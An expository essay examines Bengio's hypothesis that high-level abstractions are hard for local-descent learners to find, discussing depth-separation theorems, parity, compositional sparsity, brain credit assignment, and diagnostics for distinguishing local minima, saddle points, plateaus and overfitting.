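# Why high-level abstractions may be hard to learn: non-linear depth and effective local minima

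## The hypothesis and its premises

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, and it computes its answers in successive stages. Deep learning, which builds networks with many such stages, rests on the idea that later stages can represent more abstract features than earlier ones. In a picture, for example, the stages can represent edges, then corners and simple shapes, then whole objects. Abstract concepts may also be the hardest to learn. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who had helped revive deep learning after 2006, proposed that a learner who works alone and improves by small steps is unlikely to find concepts that need many levels of non-linear computation, because such a learner gets stuck at a mediocre solution while a much better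 one exists. He drew the proposal from experiments on artificial networks but offered it as an account of human learning and of why people need culture.

### How a network learns

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. Most of them are weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit influences another, much as the strength of a synapse does for neurons in a brain. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A layer is a group of units that work side by side, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

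The fixed function has to be non-linear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. If it were linear, extra layers would add nothing. For example, a layer that doubles its input, followed by one that triples it, does the work of a single layer that multiplies by six. As Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning*, a composition of linear operations is another linear operation. With a non-linear function in between, each layer can build on the results of the layer below, and for some functions a network with enough layers needs exponentially fewer units than one with too few. A level of non-linear computation is one stage that combines its inputs and applies a non-linear function.

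Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small changes to the parameters, and one step has the form

θ ← θ − α g

where θ is the list of all the parameters and g is an estimate of the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The learning rate α is a small constant. Suppose a network had a single parameter, currently 0, and the loss were (θ − 3)². The gradient at 0 is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the step moves the parameter to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves it to 1.08, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3. At each point the rule uses only the local slope. If there were a second, deeper valley at θ = 50, nothing in the calculation would reflect it. When each step uses only a sample of the data, the procedure is stochastic gradient descent.

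Training error is the loss on examples the learner has already seen, and it can be misleading, since a large network can memorise its examples and still do badly on others. The quantity that interests Bengio is the expected error on new examples,

C(θ) = ∫ P(z) E(θ, z) dz

where E(θ, z) is the error on an example z and P(z) is the probability that the world produces that example. Nobody can calculate C directly, because the learner does not know P. A learner that meets a fresh example at every step can nevertheless descend it, since the gradient on a fresh example equals the gradient of C on average. An animal that lives in a stream of new experience is roughly in this position. A network that passes again and again over a fixed collection of examples is not, and what it lowers is its training error. When Bengio writes of local minima he means minima of C, which differs from the usual practice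 in machine learning.

### The argument for a single learner

The paper contains eight named hypotheses, of which five make up the argument about a learner working alone:

1. Deep Abstractions: brains represent higher-level abstractions by deeper computations, which pass through more areas or take more steps in sequence over the same areas.
2. Local Descent: a single brain improves by approximate local descent, that is, by small adjustments that on average reduce its expected error.
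3. Local Minima: effective local minima limit what a single human learner can learn.
4. Deeper Harder: effective local minima tend to do more harm in the training of deeper architectures.
5. Abstractions Harder: a single human learner is therefore unlikely to discover high-level abstractions by chance, because a deep sub-network of the brain represents them.

These rest on an Optimization Hypothesis, that a learning brain approximately optimises some internal objective. Without an objective, there would be no error for the brain to reduce.

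Bengio defines a high-level abstraction as a concept that a brain can compute efficiently only by applying several different transformations in sequence. One layer of neurons can detect an edge from raw pixels, and one or two more can combine edges into corners and short curves. The concept "human" covers a huge variety of images that have little in common pixel by pixel, and "Riemann integral" covers contexts that need not look alike. This definition makes the Deep Abstractions Hypothesis nearly true by stipulation, since a concept only counts as high-level if it needs a deep computation. But one can still test whether the concepts people ordinarily call abstract are the ones that need many steps, and Bengio mentions some evidence that they are. In the visual and auditory cortex, neurons further from the senses seem to perform higher-level functions. He also predicts that people need more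 time for tasks that involve more abstract concepts.

The Local Minima Hypothesis depends on what counts as a local minimum. At a true local minimum, no small change of the parameters lowers the loss, although lower points may exist elsewhere. Bengio does not require learners to reach one. A brain may not live long enough to do so, and a learner that works from samples never quite settles, because each sample pushes it in a slightly different direction. Experimenters instead see training saturate, so that more examples bring no further visible progress. Since it is difficult to verify that a network is near a true minimum, Bengio uses the term *effective local minimum* for a state in which a given training procedure has stopped making useful progress although a clearly better solution exists. A stronger method of descent might escape from the same state. The term covers stalls with quite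 different causes. In a later survey, *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) wrote that it was not yet clear how much of the difficulty came from local minima and how much from ill-conditioning, in which the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others.

Bengio describes the Local Minima and Abstractions Harder hypotheses as "almost corollaries" of the others. This seems too strong for Local Minima, because learning by small steps doesn't imply that a learner ends up with a poor solution. Many shallow methods have a loss with a single minimum, where local descent finds the best solution available. The hypothesis therefore also requires that the loss have many places where a learner can get stuck, and that learners commonly get stuck in a poor one. The paper's evidence for this comes from artificial networks. Networks that started from different random parameters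 all ended up computing different functions, and networks that started from specially prepared parameters reached better solutions that the random starts did not reach. The second result is the more important evidence, because the different functions reached from random starts could all have been equally good.

Deeper Harder also draws on experiments with artificial networks, in which adding layers made the results worse when all the layers were trained together. Bengio expects this because many higher-level features in a deep network re-use each lower-level one. This makes the network economical, but it also makes parameters at all levels interact, so the loss becomes a much more complicated function of them. He notes in a footnote that the results got worse on new examples, while the training error could still be small because the top few layers had enough capacity to fit the training data.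 Error on new examples is the right measure for his argument, but low training error with high error on new examples is also typical of ordinary overfitting. Bengio thinks the lower layers were badly trained and the top layers made up for it by memorising. He may well be right, but the error figures alone are not enough to show it.

Bengio's argument allows that people can learn abstractions and that individuals sometimes discover them. Genes may give a learner a good starting point for some, and he suggests simple face detection, which newborns can do, as an example. But many abstractions are too recent in human history to have come from genes, so at least one person must have discovered each of these and passed it on. The rest of the theory concerns this transmission. Signals from other people act as hints about which concepts a learner should form, and a population that exchanges and recombines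 ideas searches far more widely than any one brain.

### Two meanings of depth

The word "deep" changes meaning between Deeper Harder and Abstractions Harder. The experiments behind Deeper Harder trained networks with different numbers of layers on the same task, whereas Abstractions Harder is about the same learner facing different concepts. A person's brain does not grow new areas when the subject changes from edges to integrals. Bengio presents the claim about abstractions as the human analogue of the claim about architectures, and adds only that deep networks are presumably better at representing abstractions. That gives little reason to think that the finding about deeper networks extends to more abstract concepts.

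*Network depth* is the number of levels of non-linear computation in a network. *Target depth* is the number of successive steps needed to efficiently compute the function to be learned, given the available inputs and building blocks. It depends on what is available because a system that already contains an edge detector needs fewer steps to recognise a square than one that starts from pixels.

Network depth and target depth can differ widely. A fifty-layer network trained to detect edges has a network depth of fifty and a target depth of one. An engineer could also train a two-layer network on a function that takes ten steps to compute. If that network failed, it might be because it had too few units to represent the function, in which case we would learn nothing about gradient descent from the failure. To test whether target depth makes a function hard to find, we need to train a network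 that can represent the function and see whether training finds it.

On this view, the experiments with added layers are weak evidence for Abstractions Harder. The deeper networks did worse than shallower ones on the same task. Since the shallower networks got the better score without a long chain of computation, the deeper networks must have fallen short for some reason other than the task requiring such a chain.

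Bengio links the two claims by remarking that a deep sub-network of the brain represents each high-level abstraction. If a brain recruits only as many levels as a concept needs, then learning a concept of greater target depth would mean training a longer chain of areas, and whatever makes deep networks hard to train would apply to that chain. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it depends on two assumptions. First, the difficulty of training deep networks would have to come from coordinating many levels, rather than from incidental choices such as the starting values of the weights. By 2013, however, Bengio himself was reporting that better starting values and a different non-linear function allowed researchers to train deep networks directly. Second, the brain would have to train most of the chain at once for each new concept, and people seldom learn that way. A student who meets the integral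 already has the concepts of area, sum and limit, and the integral's target depth is much smaller when counted from those concepts than from the retina.

Evidence about one kind of depth can thus change without affecting the other. If engineers found a way to train thousand-layer networks without difficulty, the Deeper Harder Hypothesis would be in doubt, at least for machines, but whether gradient descent finds functions of great target depth would still be an open question. Bengio moves towards this second question in the 2013 survey, where he suggests that "more abstract learning tasks" involve harder optimisation. He can point to a matching result, in which networks failed on an image task until they received help with its intermediate step.

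### Whether brains learn by local descent

The Local Descent Hypothesis connects the behaviour of artificial networks to people. Bengio's main argument for it is that the strengths of synapses and the wiring between neurons change only gradually, although patterns of firing change within a fraction of a second. Apart from memorising facts and events, which he sets aside, learning takes minutes, hours or days. If a brain's parameters cannot change suddenly, the brain can only move from its present configuration to nearby ones.

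Bengio explains sudden insight, an apparent counterexample, as inference, his term for changes in the state of mind while the synapses stay roughly as they are. A chance association can shake someone out of a fixed way of seeing a problem. This feels like an escape from a local minimum, but the escape is from one pattern of neural firing to another. If the new pattern explains the person's observations better, the synapses then change slightly to make it more likely in future. This explanation defends the hypothesis but also weakens it, because the brain would be searching widely among thoughts and using the results to direct its small synaptic changes, and those results may be a better guide than the local slope. Bengio accepts that inference can help learning in this way but does not estimate by how much.

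The hypothesis also needs the gradual changes in synapses to reduce some error on average, since synapses that drifted at random would change gradually too. It is hard to say which error. Bengio supposes a mixture of expected future reward and success at predicting observations. He acknowledges that survival is not a fixed objective, because it depends on other animals that are themselves learning and evolving, but he leaves that complication aside. It affects his conclusion, however, because if the objective keeps shifting, a configuration that is a local minimum this year may not be one next year.

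A theorem makes the premise easier to accept in one respect. Write u for the direction in which a learning rule changes the parameters and ∇C for the gradient of the loss. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that whenever a continuous change of the parameters lowers the loss, there is a symmetric positive definite matrix M such that

u = −M⁻¹ ∇C

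A matrix of this kind defines a distance between parameter settings, and the formula describes steepest descent under that distance. If M is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to ordinary gradient descent. The proof starts from the fact that any change that lowers the loss makes an acute angle with the downhill direction, then constructs a matrix that maps one direction onto the other. The same form holds for rules that move in discrete steps if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. A brain's learning can therefore count as a kind of descent even if the brain doesn't calculate a gradient. This is useful for Bengio's case, because Shoji and his co-authors also see compelling reasons to believe that the brain's rules cannot take the form of plain gradient descent.

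The theorem gives the Local Descent Hypothesis only limited support. It assumes that the rule improves performance, which is part of what one would want to show about brains. One constructs M after the fact and may need a different M at every moment, so the formula hardly restricts the route a learner takes. Shoji and colleagues also count a rule as effective if the loss is lower after some interval, even when it rises for a while in between. In that case, the average of the loss over the interval falls steadily. Such a rule could climb over a ridge in the original loss to reach a lower valley, which a learner caught in a local minimum in Bengio's sense cannot do.

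A brain also needs some way to find a useful direction. Bengio puts the number of synapses in a human brain at around 100 trillion, and when behaviour goes wrong, some mechanism has to determine which of them should change and in which direction. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025), successful learning by definition moves neurons' parameters in a direction that reduces error, but nobody knows how the brain adjusts the right parameters in the right neurons.

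An experiment on mice has since provided part of the answer. As MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026, Mark Harnett's laboratory connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a visual display. The mice earned a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active, and they learned to do this within a week. During learning, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that receive much of a neuron's input. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. A reward signal broadcast equally to all neurons could not have differed between the two groups, so the cortex does seem to have the neuron-specific kind of signal that a gradient-like rule requires. But the researchers had picked the neurons and tied them directly to the reward. How credit travels down through many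 levels, the case that matters for abstractions, is a harder problem.

Researchers still disagree about that problem. *Local processors* (2026), a review of what dendrites might offer artificial intelligence, describes backpropagation as biologically implausible because it requires symmetric feedback pathways and error signals that travel across layers. It describes an alternative in which each neuron changes its synapses locally, based on the mismatch between a teaching signal from above and the input from below. In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) built a model of cortical circuits that does carry out backpropagation, though they too treat the idea that real brains work this way as a hypothesis.

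Local Descent could hold under either outcome, because any rule that makes small improving changes satisfies it. The inference from machines to people is less secure, because it relies on results from artificial networks trained by gradient methods. A brain with a different learning rule might stall in different places, or at a different point in its learning.

Bengio knew that the human half of the theory lacked direct tests. He noted that changes in synaptic strength are difficult to measure in many places, although evidence that synapses are stable would be enough to show that learning proceeds by small changes. To test the claims about getting stuck, he considered raising a primate without contact with other primates or guidance from humans, and measuring its intelligence at different ages. Loneliness alone could explain a poor result, so the animal would need a caring human companion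 who taught it nothing, even by imitation. He thought an orangutan would be the most sensible choice because the species is more solitary.

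## High-level abstractions and levels of non-linear computation

Bengio's definition of high-level abstractions almost guarantees that they need many levels of non-linear computation. It is therefore more useful to test whether a network needs many levels to compute the concepts people ordinarily call abstract.

### What makes a concept abstract

Bengio's examples suggest a way to identify abstract concepts without referring to levels. He treats a concept as a region in the space of all possible inputs. If we rotate, shift and shrink one drawing of the digit 4, the resulting images form a curved surface in this space. Even this surface is difficult to learn, but Bengio counts the concept as concrete because so few things vary. The region for "human" is far more complicated. In his earlier survey, *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, Bengio points out that the region for a concept like "man"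 need not even be connected, so there may be no way to change one picture of a man gradually into another through pictures that all show a man.

On this view, a concept is more abstract when its region is more varied and convoluted. It is an open question whether such regions take many levels to compute. To connect abstraction with levels, Bengio assumes in his survey that intelligent behaviour needs "highly varying" functions, which go up and down very many times as the raw input changes. He then relies on theorems showing that some functions take an enormous number of units to compute if a network has too few levels. The assumption seems plausible, though he offers no measurement to support it. Mathematicians have improved the theorems a great deal since he wrote.

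Some researchers use "abstraction" in another sense. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, borrow the physics idea of coarse-graining, which means discarding fine detail and keeping the few quantities that matter at a larger scale. The average brightness of a photograph is abstract in this sense because it leaves out nearly everything about the picture. But a single weighted sum computes it, with no non-linear levels, so a concept can be far removed from the details of its input and still have almost no target depth.

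### What depth buys

A simple function illustrates how extra levels can save units. Let ReLU(z) stand for the larger of z and 0, which is the non-linear function described earlier, and define

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

For x between 0 and 1, T rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Mathematicians call it the tent map because of this shape, and a network needs only two ReLU units to compute it.

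The output of T can be fed into a second copy of T. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output forms a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the output forms another tent. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This network has ten hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) with two units each, or 20 units in all.

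A network with one hidden layer needs far more units. Each ReLU unit has one kink, the point where it switches between zero and a sloping line. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so a layer of w units produces at most w kinks and w + 1 pieces. A function with 1,024 pieces therefore takes at least 1,023 units. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses this kind of counting in a general proof. It shows that adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, whereas composing them can multiply the numbers.

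In this example, most of the saving comes from adding the second hidden layer. Five applications of T give a function with 32 pieces, which one hidden layer of 32 units can compute, so two such layers can compute all ten applications with 64 units. Going from one hidden layer to two saves about 960 units, and going from two to ten saves another 44. Further levels matter more as the function becomes more complicated. For a hundred applications of T, a hundred small layers need only 200 units, while two hidden layers of equal size would need about 2⁵⁰ units each (roughly a million billion).

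### Theorems about depth

Counting pieces shows that a small shallow network cannot reproduce such a function exactly. In practice a good approximation would usually be enough, but Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that small shallow networks cannot provide one either. For every whole number k and any number of inputs, there is a function with two properties:

- A ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes it exactly.
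- Every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average, over inputs between 0 and 1.

The function applies the tent map k³ + 4 times in a row to one of the inputs. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and a network that always outputs 1/2 would have an average error of 1/4. The guaranteed error of 1/64 is modest by comparison, but it doesn't shrink as k grows. The proof counts how often a network's output can cross the height 1/2. The upper bound on this count has the number of layers in the exponent but the number of units only in the base, so adding units is a poor substitute for adding layers.

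With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with 20 layers and a million units approximates it closely. The theorem is weak when k is small. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, but the theorem rules out only ten-layer networks with up to 1,024 units, so a ten-layer network with 3,012 units might do just as well.

Telgarsky compared networks of very different depths. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a single extra layer can make an exponential difference. Their function takes d inputs and depends, almost exactly, only on how far the input point lies from the origin. Two hidden layers suit this function well. The first can approximate the square of each input, the sum of these squares is the squared distance, and the second layer turns the squared distance into the answer. This takes a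 width (number of units per layer) of a constant times d to the power 19/4. With one hidden layer, the network has no place to store the squared distance. Eldan and Shamir proved that for some constant c and some distribution of inputs, every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has an expected squared error of at least c. The result holds for ReLU units and for threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise, and the weights can be as large as one likes. (Eldan and Shamir count the output as a layer and so compare "3-layer" with "2-layer" networks. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, counts only hidden layers and describes the same result as 2-layer against 1-layer.)

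For about ten years nobody could extend this kind of result to deeper pairs of networks with fixed numbers of layers. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) did so. It shows that for any fixed number of hidden layers, there is a function of d inputs that a network with one more hidden layer can compute with a width of order d⁴, while networks without the extra layer need a width exponential in d to bring their squared error below 1/24. The construction resembles the folding of the tent map. The extra layer maps 2ᵈ small, scattered regions of the input space onto one another, so the rest of the network has to compute a hard function only once for all of them. A narrow network without the extra layer fails because its first layer can place kinks in only a small share of the regions. In every other region the first layer is linear, so the network has one layer too few to compute the function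 there.

The word "efficiently" is essential in Bengio's definition. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that every ReLU network, however deep, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. If size did not matter, no function that a ReLU network can compute would have a target depth above two. But the equivalent they construct is enormous. They reduce the problem to finding the largest of n numbers, and one of their two proofs does this with a sum over all the orderings of the inputs. For ten numbers, the main formula has 10! × 2⁸ terms, or about 929 million, whereas a knockout tournament finds the largest in four rounds with nine comparisons. A smaller two-layer network for this task may exist, but Safran showed that two-layer networks must be very large for a different function. Three hidden layers of moderate width compute that function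 exactly, while any network with two hidden layers needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d units in the first, which is almost 18 million when d = 30.

### Parity and the choice of building blocks

Parity is 1 if the number of ones among the input bits is odd and 0 if it is even. It is an extreme case of a highly varying function, since flipping any single bit changes the answer. The obvious way to compute it uses XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For eight bits, we XOR the bits in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two. This tree has seven XORs in three levels. With 1,024 bits the tree has ten levels, so parity seems to need more depth as the input gets longer.

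However, a single hidden layer can also compute parity, as Eldan and Shamir note. For eight bits, the layer has eight threshold units that each receive the sum of the bits. The first unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on. The network then adds the outputs with alternating signs, starting with plus. If the input contains five ones, the first five units are on and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four ones, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. For n bits the layer needs n units, which is reasonably efficient.

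Depth still reduces the number of units needed to compute parity. If s is the number of ones among eight bits, applying the tent map three times to s/8 gives the parity. For s = 3 the values run 3/8, 3/4, 1/2, 1, and for s = 4 they run 1/2, 1, 0, 0. Six ReLU units in three hidden layers are therefore enough. For 1,024 bits, 20 ReLU units in ten hidden layers can replace 1,024 threshold units in a single hidden layer. Depth matters more in circuits of AND and OR gates. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that with any fixed number of levels, these circuits need exponentially many gates to compute parity.

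Parity thus has a target depth of one for networks of threshold units, if we accept a layer as wide as the input, but its target depth grows with the input for circuits of AND and OR gates. How Bengio's definition classifies a concept depends on the choice of building blocks and on how much width counts as efficient. Bengio and LeCun (2007) recognised in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that complexity is relative in this way. They note that parity varies a lot but has an extremely short program in the programming language C, and conclude that a learner with a suitable preference for simple descriptions could learn it from few examples.

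For human concepts, Bengio uses the brain as the standard, with each transformation in his definition carried out by a brain area or a large group of neurons. This is sensible, but we can't yet calculate anything with it. Nobody knows all the functions that one area of cortex can compute in a single step, and an area with millions of neurons might act as a very wide layer. Recognising a person probably takes the brain several steps, since the visual system works in stages, but we can't tell from the anatomy whether the concept requires that many.

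### Whether natural concepts resemble the hard functions

One objection to the depth theorems is that they concern artificial functions. A concept that switches between yes and no a thousand times as a single quantity grows from 0 to 1 is not useful, and a sawtooth with a thousand teeth is not abstract in any ordinary sense. Telgarsky acknowledged in 2015 that the hard functions in the proof form a countable family that is "in no sense dense" among functions, and in 2016 described characterising many or all of the functions that shallower networks approximate badly as an open problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise limits the lesson of Telgarsky's theorem to "some explicit functions".

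The known examples also have extreme slopes or inputs. Ten applications of the tent map produce slopes of 1,024, and the slope doubles with each further application. Safran's functions have gentle slopes, but their inputs lie at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with d, and rescaling them to a normal distance would make the slopes exponential instead. Safran explains why such extremes are hard to avoid. Earlier work by Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir implies that proving a similar gap for well-behaved functions, between three hidden layers and some larger fixed number, would settle a long-standing open problem about circuits made of threshold gates. The theorems therefore leave open whether any function with moderate slopes and inputs needs exponentially more units to approximate well with three hidden layers than with ten. Natural concepts may still be deep, but this may be very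 difficult to prove.

The depth a target needs also depends on how the input is represented. If we gave a network the squared distance from the origin as an extra input, one hidden layer would be enough for Eldan and Shamir's function. Given the parity of the first seven bits, a single XOR yields the parity of all eight. Similarly, a ten-hop path-finding problem becomes a one-hop problem for a system that already has the ninth node. Raw sensory data are also just one possible representation. Bengio and LeCun observe that the wiring from the retina to the visual areas of the brain keeps neighbouring points of the image next to each other, so the brain doesn't have to learn this arrangement. If the same fibres arrived in a random order, even detecting an edge would be much harder.

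Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues have replied to the objection about artificial functions. In *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) and later work, they argue that deep networks are efficient for functions made of parts that each take few inputs. *Position* (2025), which defends this programme, calls a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is composed of simpler functions that each depend on at most a small fixed number of variables, and the number of these functions grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Eight-bit parity fits the definition because it is composed of seven functions of two variables each.

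Such a structure avoids the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth in the number of cases as inputs are added. A full table for a function of eight variables, each taking ten values, would have 10⁸ entries. If the function were a tree of seven two-variable functions, and each intermediate result also took ten values, seven tables of 100 entries would be enough. A deep network can mirror the tree by using a small group of units to compute each function.

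*Position* also proves that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse, a theorem Poggio and Maia Fraser had put forward in 2024. The proof relies on translating any efficient program into a circuit with a manageable number of logic gates, each with a few inputs. If people recognise humans and integrals by some efficient computation, these concepts must be compositionally sparse too.

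The theorem is too general to fully support the reply. It covers sawtooths and parity as well as "human", so it can't separate natural concepts from artificial ones. It also leaves the depth open, since a circuit with a million gates might have five levels or fifty thousand. Bengio's premise depends on the narrower, empirical claim that the concepts people care about consist of meaningful parts in a hierarchy of several levels. Poggio and colleagues conceded in 2017 that their argument did not explain why practical problems should have the right structure. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) quotes their conjecture that the wiring of the human cortex imposes compositionality and that language reflects it. If that is right, our concepts have parts because our brains form concepts that way.

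*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* also offers a counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of several other masses, which does not depend on a few functions that each take a small subset of the inputs. It seems to contradict the intuitive idea but not the theorem, because a computer can simulate the path for a given time and precision by adding up forces between pairs of bodies over many small time steps, and each of these operations has few inputs. But the simulation consists of thousands of arithmetic steps, which bear little resemblance to a hierarchy of concepts like edges, shapes and objects.

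There is some evidence that images and text have a hierarchical, compositional structure. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate an image or a text by starting from noise and removing it gradually. Favero predicted that if the data came from a grammar in which larger features consist of smaller ones, there would be an abrupt change, similar to a phase transition in physics, at a certain point in the process. Experiments with both images and language confirmed this. The result supports Bengio's premise only indirectly, because it concerns how features of the data depend on one another. It does not show that a network must compute the smaller features first to recognise the larger ones efficiently.

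### Representing a function and learning it

Even if every abstract concept needed many levels, it would not follow that these concepts are hard to learn. The theorems concern whether a network of a given shape can compute a function with some setting of its parameters. They don't cover how training would find that setting, which Bengio also treats as a separate problem.

Bengio argues in an earlier survey that if the only shallow solution has a huge number of units, a learner may need a huge number of examples to adjust them all. Depth could then reduce the number of examples needed while making the search for good parameters harder. Which effect dominates may well depend on the function, and compositional sparsity does not guarantee successful learning. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions so that no efficient procedure can tell their outputs from random ones. Safran notes that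 small threshold circuits with only four levels can compute the leading candidates. If these candidates are secure, they are compositionally sparse functions that a small network can represent but no efficient learner can predict from examples. Gradient descent also has trouble with parity, which is much simpler, and with the functions that separate deep from shallow networks most strongly, because their gradients carry almost no signal about which function the network should learn.

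## What it means for gradient descent to be stuck

When gradient descent fails to find a function that the network could represent, the experimenter sees only that the loss has stopped falling. Several different situations can cause this. Some would last forever, while others would end with longer training or a better method.

Bengio's term "effective local minimum" covers all of these cases. A precise definition needs a training procedure, a number of further steps T, and two amounts ε and Δ, with Δ much larger than ε. A learner is at an effective local minimum if T more steps would lower its loss by less than ε, even though other parameter values for the same network would give a loss at least Δ lower. The same state can therefore be an effective local minimum for one procedure but not another, or for T = 1,000 but not T = 1,000,000.

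Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, a survey, divide the learner's distance from the best possible loss into two parts:

F(θ) − F* = [F(θ) − F(θ∞)] + [F(θ∞) − F*]

Here F is the training loss, θ is the learner's current state, θ∞ is the state it would reach with unlimited time, and F* is the lowest loss the network can have. The left-hand bracket is the non-convergence error, which longer training can remove if the procedure converges. The right-hand bracket is the infinite-time error, which remains however long training lasts. A learner can look equally stuck with either error.

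### States that look alike

Six states can leave a learner with a loss that no longer improves:

- A true local minimum has no lower point nearby.
- A saddle point has a gradient of zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.
- A plateau is a stretch where the loss barely changes. Plateaus often surround saddle points and minima, but they can also occur without either.
- An ill-conditioned valley is steep across and almost level along its floor.
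- A region without usable gradient signal is one where the gradient hardly depends on which function the network should learn.
- An overfitted solution has a low loss on the training examples and a high loss on new ones.

A loss with only two parameters can show how a saddle point and its plateau can look like a minimum. Sun and colleagues use (vw − 1)², the loss for a network that multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v, and should return the input unchanged. The loss is zero wherever vw = 1. The point v = w = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. If both weights rise to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.9801, but if one rises to 0.1 and the other falls to −0.1, the loss rises to 1.0201. If both weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss is still 0.98 after 25 steps but below 0.05 after 41. Someone who stopped at step 25 might have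 reported a local minimum, although this loss has no poor local minima.

Gradient descent can be slow in an ill-conditioned valley even where the gradient is not zero. For example, the slope of the loss 50x² + 0.005y² changes 10,000 times faster along x than along y. With a learning rate above 0.02, each step overshoots in x by more than the last, so the learning rate has to be small. At a learning rate of 0.01, y shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step and takes about 7,000 steps to halve.

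The overfitted solution differs from the others because its training loss may be excellent. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) study a network with two hidden units that learns the function 2 tanh(x) from noisy examples (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function). A single unit could represent this function exactly. They prove that the parameter settings that reproduce the true function are almost never critical points (points of zero gradient) of the training loss. The noise shifts the lowest point of the loss, so gradient descent cannot stop at the true function. Training passes a plateau, comes close to the true function, and then moves on to a setting that also fits the noise. In Bengio's terms this learner is stuck because its expected error on new examples is too high, which cannot be detected from the training loss.

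### Tests that tell them apart

The most informative test is to measure the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes along a given direction. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. For (vw − 1)² at the origin, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The negative eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where both weights grow together, so moving that way lowers the loss.

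| Test | Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Close to zero | The learner is near a critical point or on a plateau |
| Gradient size | Clearly above zero while the loss stays level | Probably an ill-conditioned valley, or steps too large for the curvature |
| Curvature, where the gradient is close to zero | Clearly positive in every direction | A true local minimum |
| Curvature, where the gradient is close to zero | Clearly negative in some direction | A saddle point, with a way down |
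| Curvature, where the gradient is close to zero | Near zero in many directions and negative in none | Undecided: a flat minimum, a plateau or an unusually flat saddle point |
| Longer training | A sudden drop after a long wait | A plateau, often beside a saddle point |
| Longer training | No change | Little, since the plateau may be longer still |
| Another optimiser, from the same state | A lower loss, reached without climbing | A saddle point, plateau or valley that the original method handled badly |
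| Another optimiser, from the same state | The same loss | Consistent with a true minimum, and also with a missing gradient signal |
| A start near a known solution | The learner stays there with a low loss | The network can hold the solution, and the search for it is what fails |
| A start near a known solution | The learner drifts away as its training loss falls | The solution is not a minimum of the training loss, as happens with noisy data |
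| Error on new examples | Far above the training error | An overfitted solution |

Gradient size is the easiest of these tests to misread. Methods for finding critical points often shrink the gradient step by step. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) show in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* that these methods can get stuck where the gradient is not zero. In their example, the loss for a single parameter x is x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x, so its slope is x³ − 6x + 9. The only critical point is at x = −3, but among positive values of x the slope is smallest at √2, where it is about 3.3. A method that minimises the slope from that side can stop at √2, although gradient descent would continue downhill. If the initial slope was far larger, the final slope can look like zero on a graph that shows both.

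### Saddle points in large networks

The worry about poor minima is older than deep learning. Sun and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who complained in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that researchers wrote as though getting trapped were rarely a serious problem. The small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably, and many researchers turned to methods whose loss has a single minimum. People later noticed that larger networks gave very similar results when trained from different random starts.

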